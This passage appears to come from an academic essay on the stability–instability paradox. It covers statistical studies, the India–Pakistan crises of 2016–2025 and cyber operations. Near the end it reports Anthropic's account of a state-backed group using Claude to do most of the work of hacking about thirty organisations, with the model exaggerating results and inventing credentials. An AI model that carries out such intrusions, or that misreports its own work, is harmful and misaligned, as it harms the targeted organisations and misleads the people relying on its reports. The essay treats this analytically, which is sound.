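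This is the best quantitative support for Snyder's version of the paradox, and it does not depend on South Asia. The data stop seven years before Kargil. But the way Kroenig and Trager coded stability may explain part of the result. They coded Israel and South Africa as unable to reach any other nuclear state, and India as able to reach only Pakistan. Almost every pair that included one of these countries therefore counted as unstable, even pairs that were unlikely to clash anyway, such as Israel and France or South Africa and China. The great powers could reach one another sooner, and they also had interests and quarrels all over the world. Kroenig and Trager left great-power status out of the analysis because it overlaps too closely with having nuclear weapons, so their measure of stability may partly reflect whether both countries were great powers. They found that pairs likely to become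 stable were not more prone to conflict, but they predicted stability only from the two countries' overall capabilities.

The data also don't quite match the model, because the model is about conventional war and the data include mere threats. A dispute in which one government threatens another and both back off could be a sign that deterrence works.

### A stand-in for the missing comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control to try to estimate what particular rivals would have done without nuclear weapons. Economists developed this method for cases in which one region or country experiences an event and no other is similar enough to serve as a comparison. The researcher instead builds a comparison from a weighted mix of several others.

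The comparison for India and Pakistan uses pairs of states with a similar record of conflict before 1990, excluding nuclear dyads and any pair that included India or Pakistan. Each analysis had between 17 and 27 candidate pairs. A computer program found the weighted mix that came closest to the real pair before 1990 in conflict and 21 other characteristics, such as distance, military strength, trade and type of government. The mix was 56.5 percent Egypt and Israel, 32.4 percent Greece and Turkey, 10.6 percent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and 0.5 percent Chile and Argentina. If in some later year Egypt and Israel had a conflict score of 1, Greece and Turkey 2 and the others 0, the mix would score 0.565 × 1 + 0.324 × 2, or about 1.2. That is the estimated score for India and Pakistan if they had not both acquired nuclear weapons. If the real pair scores far higher, nuclear weapons may be the reason.

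Bailo and Goldsmith examined three rivalries. Based on Powell's model, they expected the paradox to appear where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, which describes Pakistan over Kashmir and North Korea against the United States. They judged that China and India both cared little about their border after the 1960s, so they expected less conflict there, if anything.

| Dyad | Became a nuclear dyad | Typical error of the stand-in before that year | Standard deviation of the real conflict score before that year | Conflict afterwards |
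|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | 0.64 | 1.75 | Well above the stand-in |
| China–India | 1988 | 1.03 | 1.68 | Close to the stand-in, both near zero |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | 1.20 | 1.89 | Below the stand-in |

Of the three dyads, only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts. Their score jumped after 1990, while the artificial pair's score barely changed from the previous decade. The fit before 1990 was also best for India and Pakistan, with an error a little over a third of the standard deviation, compared with more than 60 percent for the other two.

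The jump mostly reflects the fact that India and Pakistan clashed nearly every year, not that their wars grew larger. Bailo and Goldsmith used a five-year average, and their data put every war with at least 1,000 deaths on one side in the same top category. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more soldiers than Kargil, but they followed quiet years and so produce a lower average. Frequent clashes without larger wars are close to what Snyder and Jervis had in mind, but a long insurgency on a disputed border would also produce them.

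The stand-in for India and Pakistan also has a weakness, because more than half of it is Egypt and Israel, who made peace in 1979 through an American-sponsored treaty. Their calm after 1990 reflects a settlement that India and Pakistan never reached. The mix fitted India and Pakistan reasonably well up to 1990, but it is a poor guide to what they would have done when Kashmiris rebelled. Israel also had nuclear weapons, so the comparison is with rivals of whom at most one had the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith allowed pairs with one nuclear state because they improved the fit and because India had been ahead of Pakistan for some years.

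The other two cases are weaker evidence against the paradox than a score of one out of three suggests. China and India largely resolved a flare-up on their border when Rajiv Gandhi visited Beijing in 1988, the year Bailo and Goldsmith start counting them as a nuclear dyad. This makes any effect of the weapons hard to separate from the effect of the visit. Both the real and the artificial scores were near zero afterwards, so the data could not have shown a reduction. The data also end in 2010, before the standoff at Doklam and the clashes of 2020.

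The data on North Korea and the United States cover only four years after 2006. North Korea's first nuclear test, that year, was small, and Bailo and Goldsmith acknowledge that the country did not show convincingly until 2013 that it could put a warhead on a missile. It is doubtful that in 2007 North Korea had the second-strike capability that the paradox requires. Bailo and Goldsmith reply that conflict between the two countries after 2010 was also mostly missile launches and verbal sparring. In earlier decades North Korea had seized an American intelligence ship and shot down an American aircraft, killing 31 people.

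A count of conflicts between pairs of nuclear states can miss attacks on their allies. In March 2010 a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, and 46 of its crew died. The conflict score for North Korea and the United States that year was only 2, because no Americans died. Yet an attack on a nuclear power's ally is the kind of violence that American strategists worried about in Europe.

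Synthetic control needs a long record from before both states had nuclear weapons, so Bailo and Goldsmith could not apply it to the United States and the Soviet Union, the rivalry for which Snyder developed the paradox. They looked at the raw figures instead. Conflict between the two rose after the United States acquired the bomb in 1945, but did not clearly rise again when the Soviet Union acquired its own. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose after China's first test in 1964, as the paradox predicts, and fell about two decades later.

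### Why one rivalry cannot support a general law

Most writing on the paradox is about the United States and the Soviet Union or about India and Pakistan. Bailo and Goldsmith suspect that scholars chose these cases because they seemed to fit. That would be selection on the dependent variable, which means picking cases by their outcome. A study limited to rivals that fought after acquiring nuclear weapons can't show whether the weapons made a difference. It also needs to include rivals that acquired them and had little conflict, such as China and India in the 1990s.

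India and Pakistan are also a single rivalry in which each year's violence follows from the year before, so 21 years of clashes in Kashmir do not amount to 21 independent tests. And the likely causes of the violence came before the weapons or at the same time. Bailo and Goldsmith date the start of the insurgency to 1987, three years before they count Pakistan as a nuclear state. Synthetic control can remove the effect of changes that also affected Egypt, Israel, Greece and Turkey, but not the effect of a rebellion in Kashmir.

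A defender of the paradox can reply that Pakistan was already close to a bomb in 1987, as Benazir Bhutto's account suggests, and that her government supported the insurgency because of it. If that is right, 1990 is too late a date and the comparison still understates the effect of the weapons. Statistics cannot settle this because researchers disagree about when Pakistan's capability began to influence either government. Kroenig and Trager treat India as a nuclear state from its first test in 1974, while Bailo and Goldsmith use 1988.

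Another defence is to narrow the claim to weak revisionist states that face a stronger nuclear neighbour, the only states Kapur's argument covers. But scholars worked out those conditions largely by studying Pakistan, so the Pakistani case can't be used to test them. North Korea is the obvious second case, and the limited evidence from it goes against the claim.

In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bailo and Goldsmith (2022), in *Ignore the Paradox*, urged Western governments not to rely on the theory. They noted that other scholars had drawn opposite lessons from it. Andrew Kydd thought it gave hope that the war would not escalate, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson thought it made a wider conventional war more likely. The theory could support either lesson because neither Snyder nor Powell had said exactly where low-level conflict ends. Bailo and Goldsmith's advice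 may be too strong. Finding no effect in a handful of rivalries, with a method that fits two of them loosely, is a reason to doubt the general law but does not refute it.

### Conflicts that the dispute data leave out

The studies so far mostly count what governments do openly to each other. They leave out much of what the paradox is supposed to explain, since Pakistan acted in Kashmir mainly by supporting militants. Kyle Atwell, an American special forces officer, and David Logan, a political scientist at Tufts University, think earlier studies disagreed because of this omission. Their article, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), adds an indicator for indirect conflict to the existing data and finds that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode about the article,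 lists several forms of indirect conflict, including proxy war, security assistance to other countries' forces, covert action and cyber operations.

If the result holds up, Bell and Miller could be right that pairs of nuclear states do not clash directly more often than other pairs, even if Snyder is also right that nuclear weapons move conflict to lower levels. The result would also fit the proxy wars of the Cold War.

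Atwell and Logan's result faces the same objection as Rauchhaus's. The United States and the Soviet Union had the money, allies and ideological reasons to arm opposite sides in foreign wars, and they would probably have done so without nuclear weapons. Countries such as Botswana and Costa Rica have reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons for not fighting proxy wars with each other. A stronger test would compare the same rivals before and after both became nuclear states, as Bailo and Goldsmith did with open disputes. For India and Pakistan, that comparison would have to include the infiltrations of 1947 and 1965.

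## Balakot 2019 and the fighting of May 2025: a rising level of force

The main studies of open disputes stop in 2010 or earlier, when India still kept its small raids across the Line of Control secret. On 18 September 2016 four militants attacked an army camp at Uri, in Indian Kashmir, and killed nineteen soldiers. India blamed Jaish-e-Mohammed. Ten nights later five teams of Indian soldiers crossed the line along a front of 150 kilometres, attacked places where militants gathered before infiltrating, and returned before dawn. Indian units had made similar raids before, as Sood notes, but this time the army and the foreign ministry announced the raids at a joint briefing a few hours later. Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place and said shelling had killed the two soldiers it lost that night. The denial spared its government from having to retaliate. Yusuf and Zeb think it may also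 have encouraged the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to believe he could use limited force and rely on Washington to hold Pakistan back.

### Balakot, February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a Kashmiri militant drove a car full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary troops in Pulwama district. Counts of the dead range from 40 to 46. Jaish claimed the attack within hours. India was less than two months from a general election, and Modi's government promised to retaliate.

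In the early hours of 26 February, twelve Indian Mirage 2000 jets flew into Pakistani airspace and bombed what India called a Jaish training camp at Balakot, in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. They were back in Indian airspace after about four minutes. The target lay outside disputed Kashmir, in territory that India had not attacked since the 1971 war. Indian officials stressed that the target was "non-military" to signal to Pakistan that they wanted to stop there.

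The Indian air force claimed that the bombs had destroyed several buildings and killed more than 350 militants. Pakistan said there was no camp and that the bombs had fallen on a hillside. Yusuf and Zeb write that satellite images showed little damage beyond vegetation, and that India then began to describe the strike's purpose as a show of resolve. Yusuf is a former Pakistani official, so he is not a neutral judge of the images. But he and Zeb also report that India's own foreign minister later acknowledged that no Pakistani citizen had died, and she had no motive to play down a success.

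Pakistan replied in daylight on 27 February. By Pakistan's account, its pilots locked on to military targets in Indian Kashmir, including an ammunition dump, then dropped their weapons about 500 yards away to show that they could have hit the targets. Indian fighters took off to intercept the Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, who had parachuted into Pakistani Kashmir. India also claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down an Indian Su-30, but both of these claims are disputed.

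The capture made the crisis more dangerous because Modi now faced an election with an Indian officer in Pakistani custody. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner in Pakistan, has said that Pakistan had credible information that India had prepared to launch nine missiles. Indian newspapers reported that the government had picked six targets, though the government publicly denied deploying any missiles. Pakistan chose targets in India for a conventional reply.

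Both countries also raised the nuclear danger with foreign governments. Pakistan's military spokesman drew attention to a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and added, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". Its foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to tell them that India had moved a missile unit towards the border. Sood points out that the shortest-range version of India's Prithvi missile carried only conventional warheads by then, while longer-range versions stayed with the nuclear forces. A report of a missile on the move could therefore easily alarm people who did not know which version it was.

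Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later said that Indian officials had told him Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief told the US national security adviser, John Bolton, that India had moved its nuclear weapons first. Pompeo wrote that his staff needed a few hours to persuade each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration in Pompeo's account, and Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani leaders never thought India was about to put nuclear warheads on its missiles.

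Going by these accounts, the two governments may have misread each other, or they may have exaggerated their alarm to get Washington to intervene. If the alarm was real, leaders had less control over the crisis than they later claimed. Exaggerating it was also risky, because the other side might have believed the warning and acted on it.

The raid on Balakot carried a similar danger. India used Mirage 2000s, which Sood lists among the aircraft it has relied on to deliver nuclear weapons. Pakistani commanders did not know until daylight what the jets had hit, and Yusuf and Zeb observe that the commanders could have mistaken the raid for an attempt to disarm Pakistan. They waited for morning before deciding anything, and their patience mattered as much as India's choice of a small target.

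Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister, tried to phone Modi, but India refused the call. On 28 February Khan announced in parliament that he would release the pilot, Varthaman, as a gesture of peace, and Varthaman was home the next evening. Modi told election crowds there would have been a night of bloodshed if Pakistan had not released him. Kidwai claimed Pakistan's retaliation had "restored strategic stability". Since each government believed its own firmness had worked, neither had much reason to act more cautiously the next time.

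### Pahalgam and the strikes of 7 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, a group that India regards as a cover for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false-flag operation and asked for an international investigation. India published little evidence tying Pakistan to the group. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway because of Pakistan's record, as Christopher Clary reports in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

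India responded first with economic and diplomatic measures. On 23 April it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which has divided the region's rivers between the two countries since 1960. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and announced that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war and respond "across the complete spectrum of National Power". Economic strangulation was one of the conditions for nuclear use that Kidwai had listed in 2002, and Pakistani officials had said that year that ending the treaty would meet it. Suspending the treaty did not itself cut off Pakistan's water, so India had not met the condition, but it had threatened to do so before using any military force.

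Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites in what it called Operation Sindoor. Seven were in or close to Kashmir, where the Indian army reportedly used guided artillery and munitions dropped from drones. India used cruise missiles and glide bombs against the other two, the headquarters of Lashkar at Muridke and of Jaish at Bahawalpur, deep in Pakistani Punjab. India had held back from striking Muridke after the Mumbai attacks, but now it wanted to show that no place in Pakistan was too sensitive to attack.

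The strikes took 25 minutes. Afterwards India's director of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that India had hit only terrorist sites and would do no more unless Pakistan escalated. Sood thinks this was a chance to stop, because India could say it had punished the militants and Pakistan could say it had shot down Indian jets. Pakistan chose to retaliate.

### From 7 May to the ceasefire

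Pakistan sent drones towards Indian military bases in 15 places on the night of 7 May, according to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. On 8 May India used drones against Pakistani radars, and Pakistan aimed drones and missiles at 36 places between the Himalayas and the Arabian Sea. India's weapons included Israeli Harop and Harpy loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. Artillery fire across the Line of Control grew heavier throughout the fighting and caused many of the deaths on both sides.

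On the night of 9 May, Pakistan launched a larger attack and claimed to have struck 26 targets. The next morning India hit nine airfields and three air defence units, from Skardu in the north to Jacobabad in the south. The ceasefire began at 5 p.m. on 10 May. Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died in the four days of fighting.

The two governments' claims about losses differ widely, and outsiders could check only some of them.

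| Subject | Official claims | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People killed by India's strikes on 7 May | India: more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan: 40 civilians, 15 of them children | Pakistan had expected an attack and emptied some likely targets, so the Stimson Center paper rates a large toll of militants as unlikely |
| Indian aircraft lost | Pakistan: five, then six. India gave no number in the first weeks | Photographs and video show three crash sites in India, and other evidence supports up to four losses |
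| Pakistani aircraft lost | India: 13, in briefings held in 2026 | By late May 2025 India had published no proof of its first claims |
| Damage to Indian bases | Pakistan: 26 targets struck. India: limited damage at four air stations | Almost no visible damage |

The total of 13 Pakistani aircraft comes from Indian military briefings that DRAS summarised. India's aircraft losses on 7 May are the best documented of the conflict. The Wire, citing a study by the Swiss military historian Adrien Fontanellaz, reports that wreckage has been identified from one Rafale, one Mirage 2000 and a third jet that was either a MiG-29 or a Su-30. Pakistan does not fly the Rafale or the Mirage 2000. NBR counts all four types as lost.

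Fontanellaz argues that India recovered from this bad start by wearing down Pakistan's radars and missile batteries until it had air superiority over much of the country, which forced Islamabad to ask for a ceasefire. ThePrint put this conclusion in its headline, *IAF achieved air superiority in Op Sindoor, forced Pakistan to seek ceasefire* (2026). *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes* (Bilal, 2026), a Pakistani rebuttal, puts India's losses at seven jets and objects that Fontanellaz reaches a firm verdict while conceding that accurate damage assessment may be impossible. Clary's evidence supports part of each position. India could hit targets across Pakistan with precision, most of all on 10 May, but he found no sign that crewed aircraft from either country had entered the other's airspace, even on the last day, so air superiority here can only mean that India's long-range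 weapons got through.

### Who ended the fighting

On 8 May the US vice president, J. D. Vance, said that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". Within a day he called Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. American officials had seen alarming intelligence and had heard that Pakistan's National Command Authority was about to meet. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, then called Pakistan's army chief and both foreign ministers. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before either government did, and he has claimed ever since that he prevented a nuclear war.

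Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, thanked him. India insists that the two countries' directors of military operations settled the ceasefire without outside help. Both accounts can be true, because the two officers agreed the ceasefire by phone after Rubio had told each government that the other was willing to stop. Clary judges that the United States played a major part, especially in the final hours, and was the most effective mediator.

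It is harder to say which side wanted to stop first. India's supporters say Pakistan asked for the ceasefire after the attacks on its airfields. Yusuf and Zeb write that India turned to Washington as Pakistan began its own attack. American officials spoke to both governments on the day each was bombing the other, so each could truthfully report the other had been talking to the Americans.

Pakistan's role in the nuclear alarm is also unclear. Its defence minister said the National Command Authority had not met, while Yusuf and Zeb say Sharif called a meeting and then cancelled it. Apart from this, Sood, on the Indian side, and Yusuf and Zeb, on the Pakistani side, agree that neither country made nuclear threats. In both 2019 and 2025, the United States became active soon after it learned of such a meeting, whether held or only planned. Pakistan may therefore be able to draw the United States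 in without mentioning nuclear weapons.

### Drones, missiles and false reports

Clary lists three weapons that were new to conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and both used drones to cause damage. Indian air defences appear to have stopped most of the Pakistani drones and missiles.

These weapons also changed the political risks of attacking. In 2019 the capture of a pilot made the crisis more dangerous, but his release then gave both governments a way to end it. An attack by drones, or by aircraft that fire from their own side of the border, leaves no pilot for the other side to capture. A government can therefore attack at less political risk, but it loses one way to end the crisis.

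Ladwig (2026), who studies war at King's College London, treats India's first night as a trade-off between political signalling and protecting its own forces. An air force would normally attack enemy radars and missile batteries first. India left them alone on 7 May to show that it was not attacking Pakistan's military, and it lost several aircraft. From 8 May it did attack air defences. The lesson for the next war is dangerous, because an Indian commander who wants to avoid such losses will ask to hit Pakistani military targets from the start.

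Sood adds that, according to early assessments, China helped Pakistan with real-time information for warning and targeting. The combatants' reports of AI-assisted targeting and cyber attacks are much weaker evidence than the missile debris, because the use of software can't be photographed like the wreck of a Rafale. Indian officers have said that AI software helped them combine intelligence and sensor data, and officials reported many attempted intrusions into Indian computer networks.

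False information was easy to find. Indian television channels reported the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi, neither of which had happened. Pakistan's army alleged that Indian missiles aimed at Pakistan had landed near the Indian city of Amritsar, a claim Clary thinks was invented. Fabricated videos circulated, including one in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. These stories mainly misled the public, and no evidence has emerged that a commander acted on one. But they could make a ceasefire harder to accept for people who had just heard that their side was winning, and Indian officials who announced the truce received heavy abuse online.

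### From 1999 to 2025

| Crisis | Indian force: reach and weapons | Pakistani force: reach and weapons | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Stayed on its own side of the Line of Control; infantry, artillery, aircraft | 8 to 12 km across the line; disguised soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles | About two and a half months |
| Standoff, 2001–02 | No attack; full mobilisation | No attack; full mobilisation | Ten months |
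| Mumbai, 2008 | No attack | No attack by regular forces; Lashkar gunmen, with help from parts of the ISI | Three days of terrorism |
| Uri, 2016 | A short way across the line; commandos on foot | No acknowledged reply | One night |
| Balakot, 2019 | Beyond Kashmir, into Khyber Pakhtunkhwa; bombs from crewed jets | Indian Kashmir only; air-dropped weapons aimed to miss | Two days |
| May 2025 | Punjab and airfields across Pakistan; cruise missiles, glide bombs, drones, artillery | Bases across northern and western India; drones, ballistic missiles, artillery | Four days |

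Since 2016 each Indian response has reached further and used more powerful weapons, and Pakistan's replies have grown with them, though this trend rests on only three cases. Kargil, however, lasted far longer than the fighting of 2025 and killed more than five times as many people, which may be why observers disagree about how severe the 2025 crisis was. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence since Kargil, while *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study for the British American Security Information Council, calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971.

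### India below the threshold

Scholars usually apply the paradox to revisionist states. India wants to keep the Line of Control where it is, but since 2016 it has crossed the line or fired across it three times, each time counting on the fighting to stay below the nuclear threshold. A contributor to South Asian Voices (2025) reads this as a sign that the paradox still applies to South Asia. If so, it can apply to any state that expects to gain from a limited fight, including one that only wants to punish an attacker.

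*India and Pakistan* (2025), an essay in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that India is probing to find out how much force Pakistan will absorb. Despite Pakistan's policy of full spectrum deterrence, India has attacked three times without a nuclear reply, and Indian leaders may conclude that Pakistan's real nuclear threshold is much higher than its stated one. The essay argues that this conclusion would be wrong, because Pakistan always meant to answer limited attacks with conventional weapons. It also warns that countries do not always escalate one step at a time, and that attacks on radars and command posts could damage systems Pakistan needs to control its nuclear weapons.

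In an anniversary collection from CAPSS, an Indian institute that studies air power, one contributor reaches the opposite verdict, writing that the operation "restored deterrence credibility" and demonstrated control over escalation (CAPSS, 2026). The claim about escalation is doubtful, because India had intended to stop after 25 minutes and instead fought for four days. Its air force had to change targets after the first night's losses, and the Dawn essay links the later attacks on Pakistani air bases to those losses.

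The red-line reading seems to describe what the two governments believed. McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, and concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation, which made them bolder with conventional force. In the 2019 classification of nuclear crises, the fighting would belong with Doklam, not the Cuban missile crisis.

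Her method is meant to show perceptions, which can be wrong. Her interviewees looked back on a crisis that had ended without disaster, and few if any of them had made the decisions. Clary found that each government was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably mistook some replies the other had meant as proportionate for escalation. Officials in Washington thought the fighting might get out of control. Leaders can act on the red-line belief even if the brinkmanship reading describes the danger better, and they would find out only when something went wrong.

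These crises have somewhat weakened Kapur's version of the brinkmanship reading but have not refuted it. He argued that fear of nuclear war protected Pakistan from full-scale retaliation. India has still not sent ground troops across the border to take territory, which is the kind of attack that Pakistan's Nasr missile is meant to deter. Cruise missiles and drones gave India a way to strike without a ground invasion. Pakistan's nuclear weapons now protect it from invasion but from little else, so sponsoring an attack on India exposes it to heavier retaliation than in 2001 or 2008.

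Neither reading explains why India changed when it did, since both countries had nuclear weapons in 2008 as well as in 2016. Modi had come to power promising a harder policy, and Yusuf and Zeb attribute much of the change to his need to satisfy voters. The United States went from opposing any Indian use of force to accepting some of it as self-defence. By 2025 India also had long-range weapons it had lacked in 2019. Nuclear stability may have made limited strikes possible, but politics and technology probably determined when India began to use them.

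### India's policy after May 2025 and the period to December 2026

In a speech on 12 May 2025, Modi said India had only paused Operation Sindoor. He said India would treat any terrorist attack as an act of war, would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments behind them, and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Sood concludes that next time India might not limit its first strike to militant sites. He also worries that the policy makes it harder to find a way out of a crisis, since Modi has ruled out talks with Pakistan.

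Such a promise can trap the government that makes it. An attacker who wants a war between the two countries now knows how to start one, even if Pakistan's leaders don't want it. But India has not applied the policy as automatically as the speech implied. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. The Indian government called it terrorism but did not attack Pakistan.

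In October 2026 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, warned that the country would answer new attacks from across the border with more force than before. As proof he cited the operations that followed the attacks at Uri, Pulwama and Pahalgam, and he mentioned no later ones, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan issues Blunt Warning to New Delhi* (2026). Pakistan's foreign ministry promised a forceful response to any attack. In November the Indus treaty was still suspended and the two countries had almost no diplomatic contact, as Infobae's *Pakistán denunció un ataque con drones que mató a dos soldados* (2026) reports. By the start of December 2026 they had not exchanged strikes again.

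Both armed forces are preparing for another long-range war. India plans to add a fifth Russian S-400 air defence system by February 2027 and to build more long-range weapons, while Pakistan is buying submarines from China and attack drones from Turkey, according to DNA India's *India to deploy fifth S-400 to guard 740 km LoC*. One Indian officer expects the side with longer-range missiles and better defences to have the advantage. Rana (2026) reports in *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’, China ties can’t be hostage* that General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, has said Pakistan's new defence pacts could make it overconfident.

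Violence in Indian Kashmir has fallen sharply, which supporters of India's policy could take as proof that it works. *India Is Winning Kashmir* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports 32 deaths linked to terrorism there in 2026, up to 26 November, compared with 92 in 2025, 452 in 2018 and more than 4,000 in 2001. Security forces lost four members, their first single-digit total since 1989 (Kakkar, *India*, 2026).

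Most of the decline came before Operation Sindoor, and Kakkar links the collapse of local recruitment to arrests and the seizure of property. Some militants may also no longer appear in the official count, because police now look for people who live ordinary lives between attacks. The strike on Balakot did not prevent the killings at Pahalgam six years later. A quiet 18 months is consistent with successful deterrence, but is too short to distinguish deterrence from better policing.

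Pakistan accuses India of backing militants on its soil, as Pakistan itself has long been accused of doing in India. Separatists in Balochistan have fought the Pakistani state for decades, and the army calls them Indian proxies. On 14 November 2026 it said that groups financed and equipped by India had carried out an armed drone attack that killed two soldiers. India has rejected such accusations before. Militants in Balochistan and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa carried out about 60 drone attacks in the first half of 2026, compared with 13 in the same period of 2025, but they use commercial models that a group can buy without a government's help. The evidence of Indian involvement comes only from the Pakistani army. If Pakistan's leaders believe it, however, they could claim the right that Modi claimed on 12 May 2025 and answer the next bombing in Balochistan with a strike on India.

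## Cyber operations and military AI below the nuclear threshold

A government can also hurt a nuclear rival by breaking into its computer networks, without using soldiers, drones or militants. Cyber operations range from espionage, which copies secrets, to disruption, which temporarily interrupts a service, to degradation, which damages the systems themselves.

*Coercion through Cyberspace*, by Lindsay and Gartzke, applies the stability–instability paradox to cyber conflict. States that avoid war with each other still often spy, steal and disrupt, but they keep most of these operations small. As in the nuclear version, neither government wants an open war, and both expect that a stolen file or a website knocked offline for an afternoon will not start one. An attack that cut off a capital's electricity might bring a military reply, so governments have reason to avoid it.

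The cyber version of the paradox does not depend on nuclear weapons. An air force or the threat of sanctions could also deter a larger attack, so frequent hacking between two nuclear states does not show that their arsenals caused it.

In their later book, *Elements of Deterrence*, Gartzke and Lindsay call cyberspace unsuitable for a strategy of war but ideal for a strategy of deception. Hackers need the victim not to know how they got in, which makes hacking useful for theft but awkward for threats. When Pakistan tested three types of missile in 2002, it showed India that the missiles worked, and it could still use the rest of its stock. But a government that demonstrates a way into its rival's power grid shows the rival what to repair.

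### Fear of war or a weak weapon

Cyber operations may also stay small because large ones seldom get a government what it wants. Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberwar cannot achieve conquest by itself and usually cannot coerce an opponent either. He expected it to accompany ordinary force more often than replace it, and to strengthen countries that already benefit from the existing order. Pakistan could hope to keep the heights its soldiers occupied at Kargil, but hackers cannot hold territory, so a revisionist state has less to gain from them.

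*Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviews how states used cyber operations to coerce each other between 2000 and 2014. Governments used espionage to gather intelligence and disruption to signal to rivals by harassing them, but neither visibly changed the target's behaviour in the near term. Targets made concessions only occasionally, often after operations that degraded their systems and usually when the United States was involved. The United States could also threaten its targets with sanctions or bombing, so the cyber operations may have contributed little even to these few successes.

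Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, is another sceptic who examined the problem in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017). Her later essay, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025), follows Schelling in listing what a deterrent threat needs. The threatening state must communicate clearly, threaten something the other side values, be believed, and convince the other side that it will be left alone if it complies. Cyber operations make most of these requirements harder to meet. A vague threat is easy to doubt, but a precise one reveals the weapon. A victim who gives in also cannot be sure that the intruder has left its network.

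Both explanations predict many small operations and few large ones, so the number of each does not show which explanation is right. The behaviour of states at war is more informative. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* asks why the most powerful states have avoided cyber operations with physical consequences even when they faced conventional war. If states held back mainly for fear of starting a war, they should hold back less once a war has begun. Continued restraint fits the sceptics' view that such operations do not achieve much. But a government already at war can still fear a larger one, so this evidence supports the sceptics only weakly.

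AI's effect on cyber operations depends on why those operations have stayed small, which is disputed. If fear of war limits them, better tools would produce more small intrusions but not necessarily large ones. If weak tools limit them, better tools could allow larger operations.

Timing may matter too. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jervis and Jason Healey, argues that cyber operations can release pressure in calm periods because they let governments hurt each other without using force. It argues that they can also destabilise an acute crisis, giving each side more reason to do something dangerous. An intrusion into a radar network may be routine spying in an ordinary month, but during a mobilisation it may look like preparation for an air raid.

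### What AI changes

Lonergan treats AI as a general-purpose technology that improves other capabilities, as electricity does. In cyber operations, it can help attackers find weaknesses faster and act against more targets, and help defenders find and stop intrusions without waiting for a person. She does not expect AI to have a uniform effect on deterrence, partly because it speeds up both sides.

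In cyber operations, AI mainly saves skilled labour. A government has a limited number of good hackers, and each can work on only a few targets at once. If software does most of the routine work, the same staff can attack more organisations, and a state with fewer experts can attempt operations it would previously have had to buy or forgo. For regional rivals, saving skilled labour may matter more than saving money.

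The best-known example was a spying campaign reported in November 2025 by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It was confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. By its account, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times making several requests a second, and people stepped in at only a few important decisions. The group succeeded in a few cases. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented login details, so the operators still had to check its work.

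Outside security researchers questioned this account, saying Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm the campaign. Some doubted that the AI had been as independent as the company claimed, and others pointed out that ordinary hacking software already automated much of this work. Only Anthropic could see how the group had used its model, but it also had a commercial interest in showing that the model was powerful and that its staff could catch abuse.

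Even if Anthropic's figures are right, AI reduced the human work in this campaign more than it changed the outcome. The campaign reached many targets but breached only a few, and it sought information without trying to coerce anyone. It fits both the cyber version of the paradox and the sceptics' view, because a state used a better tool for spying on companies and ministries, which governments had long done without AI.

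There is less evidence from regional rivalries. The Indian reports of AI use and cyber attacks in May 2025 do not show that AI-enabled hacking affected the outcome. A regional power also needs access to a capable model. A company can close the accounts of a group it catches, as Anthropic did, but it has no such control over an open-weight model, which a government can download and run on its own computers. How much help regional rivals can get from AI therefore depends partly on how far openly available models trail the best commercial ones.

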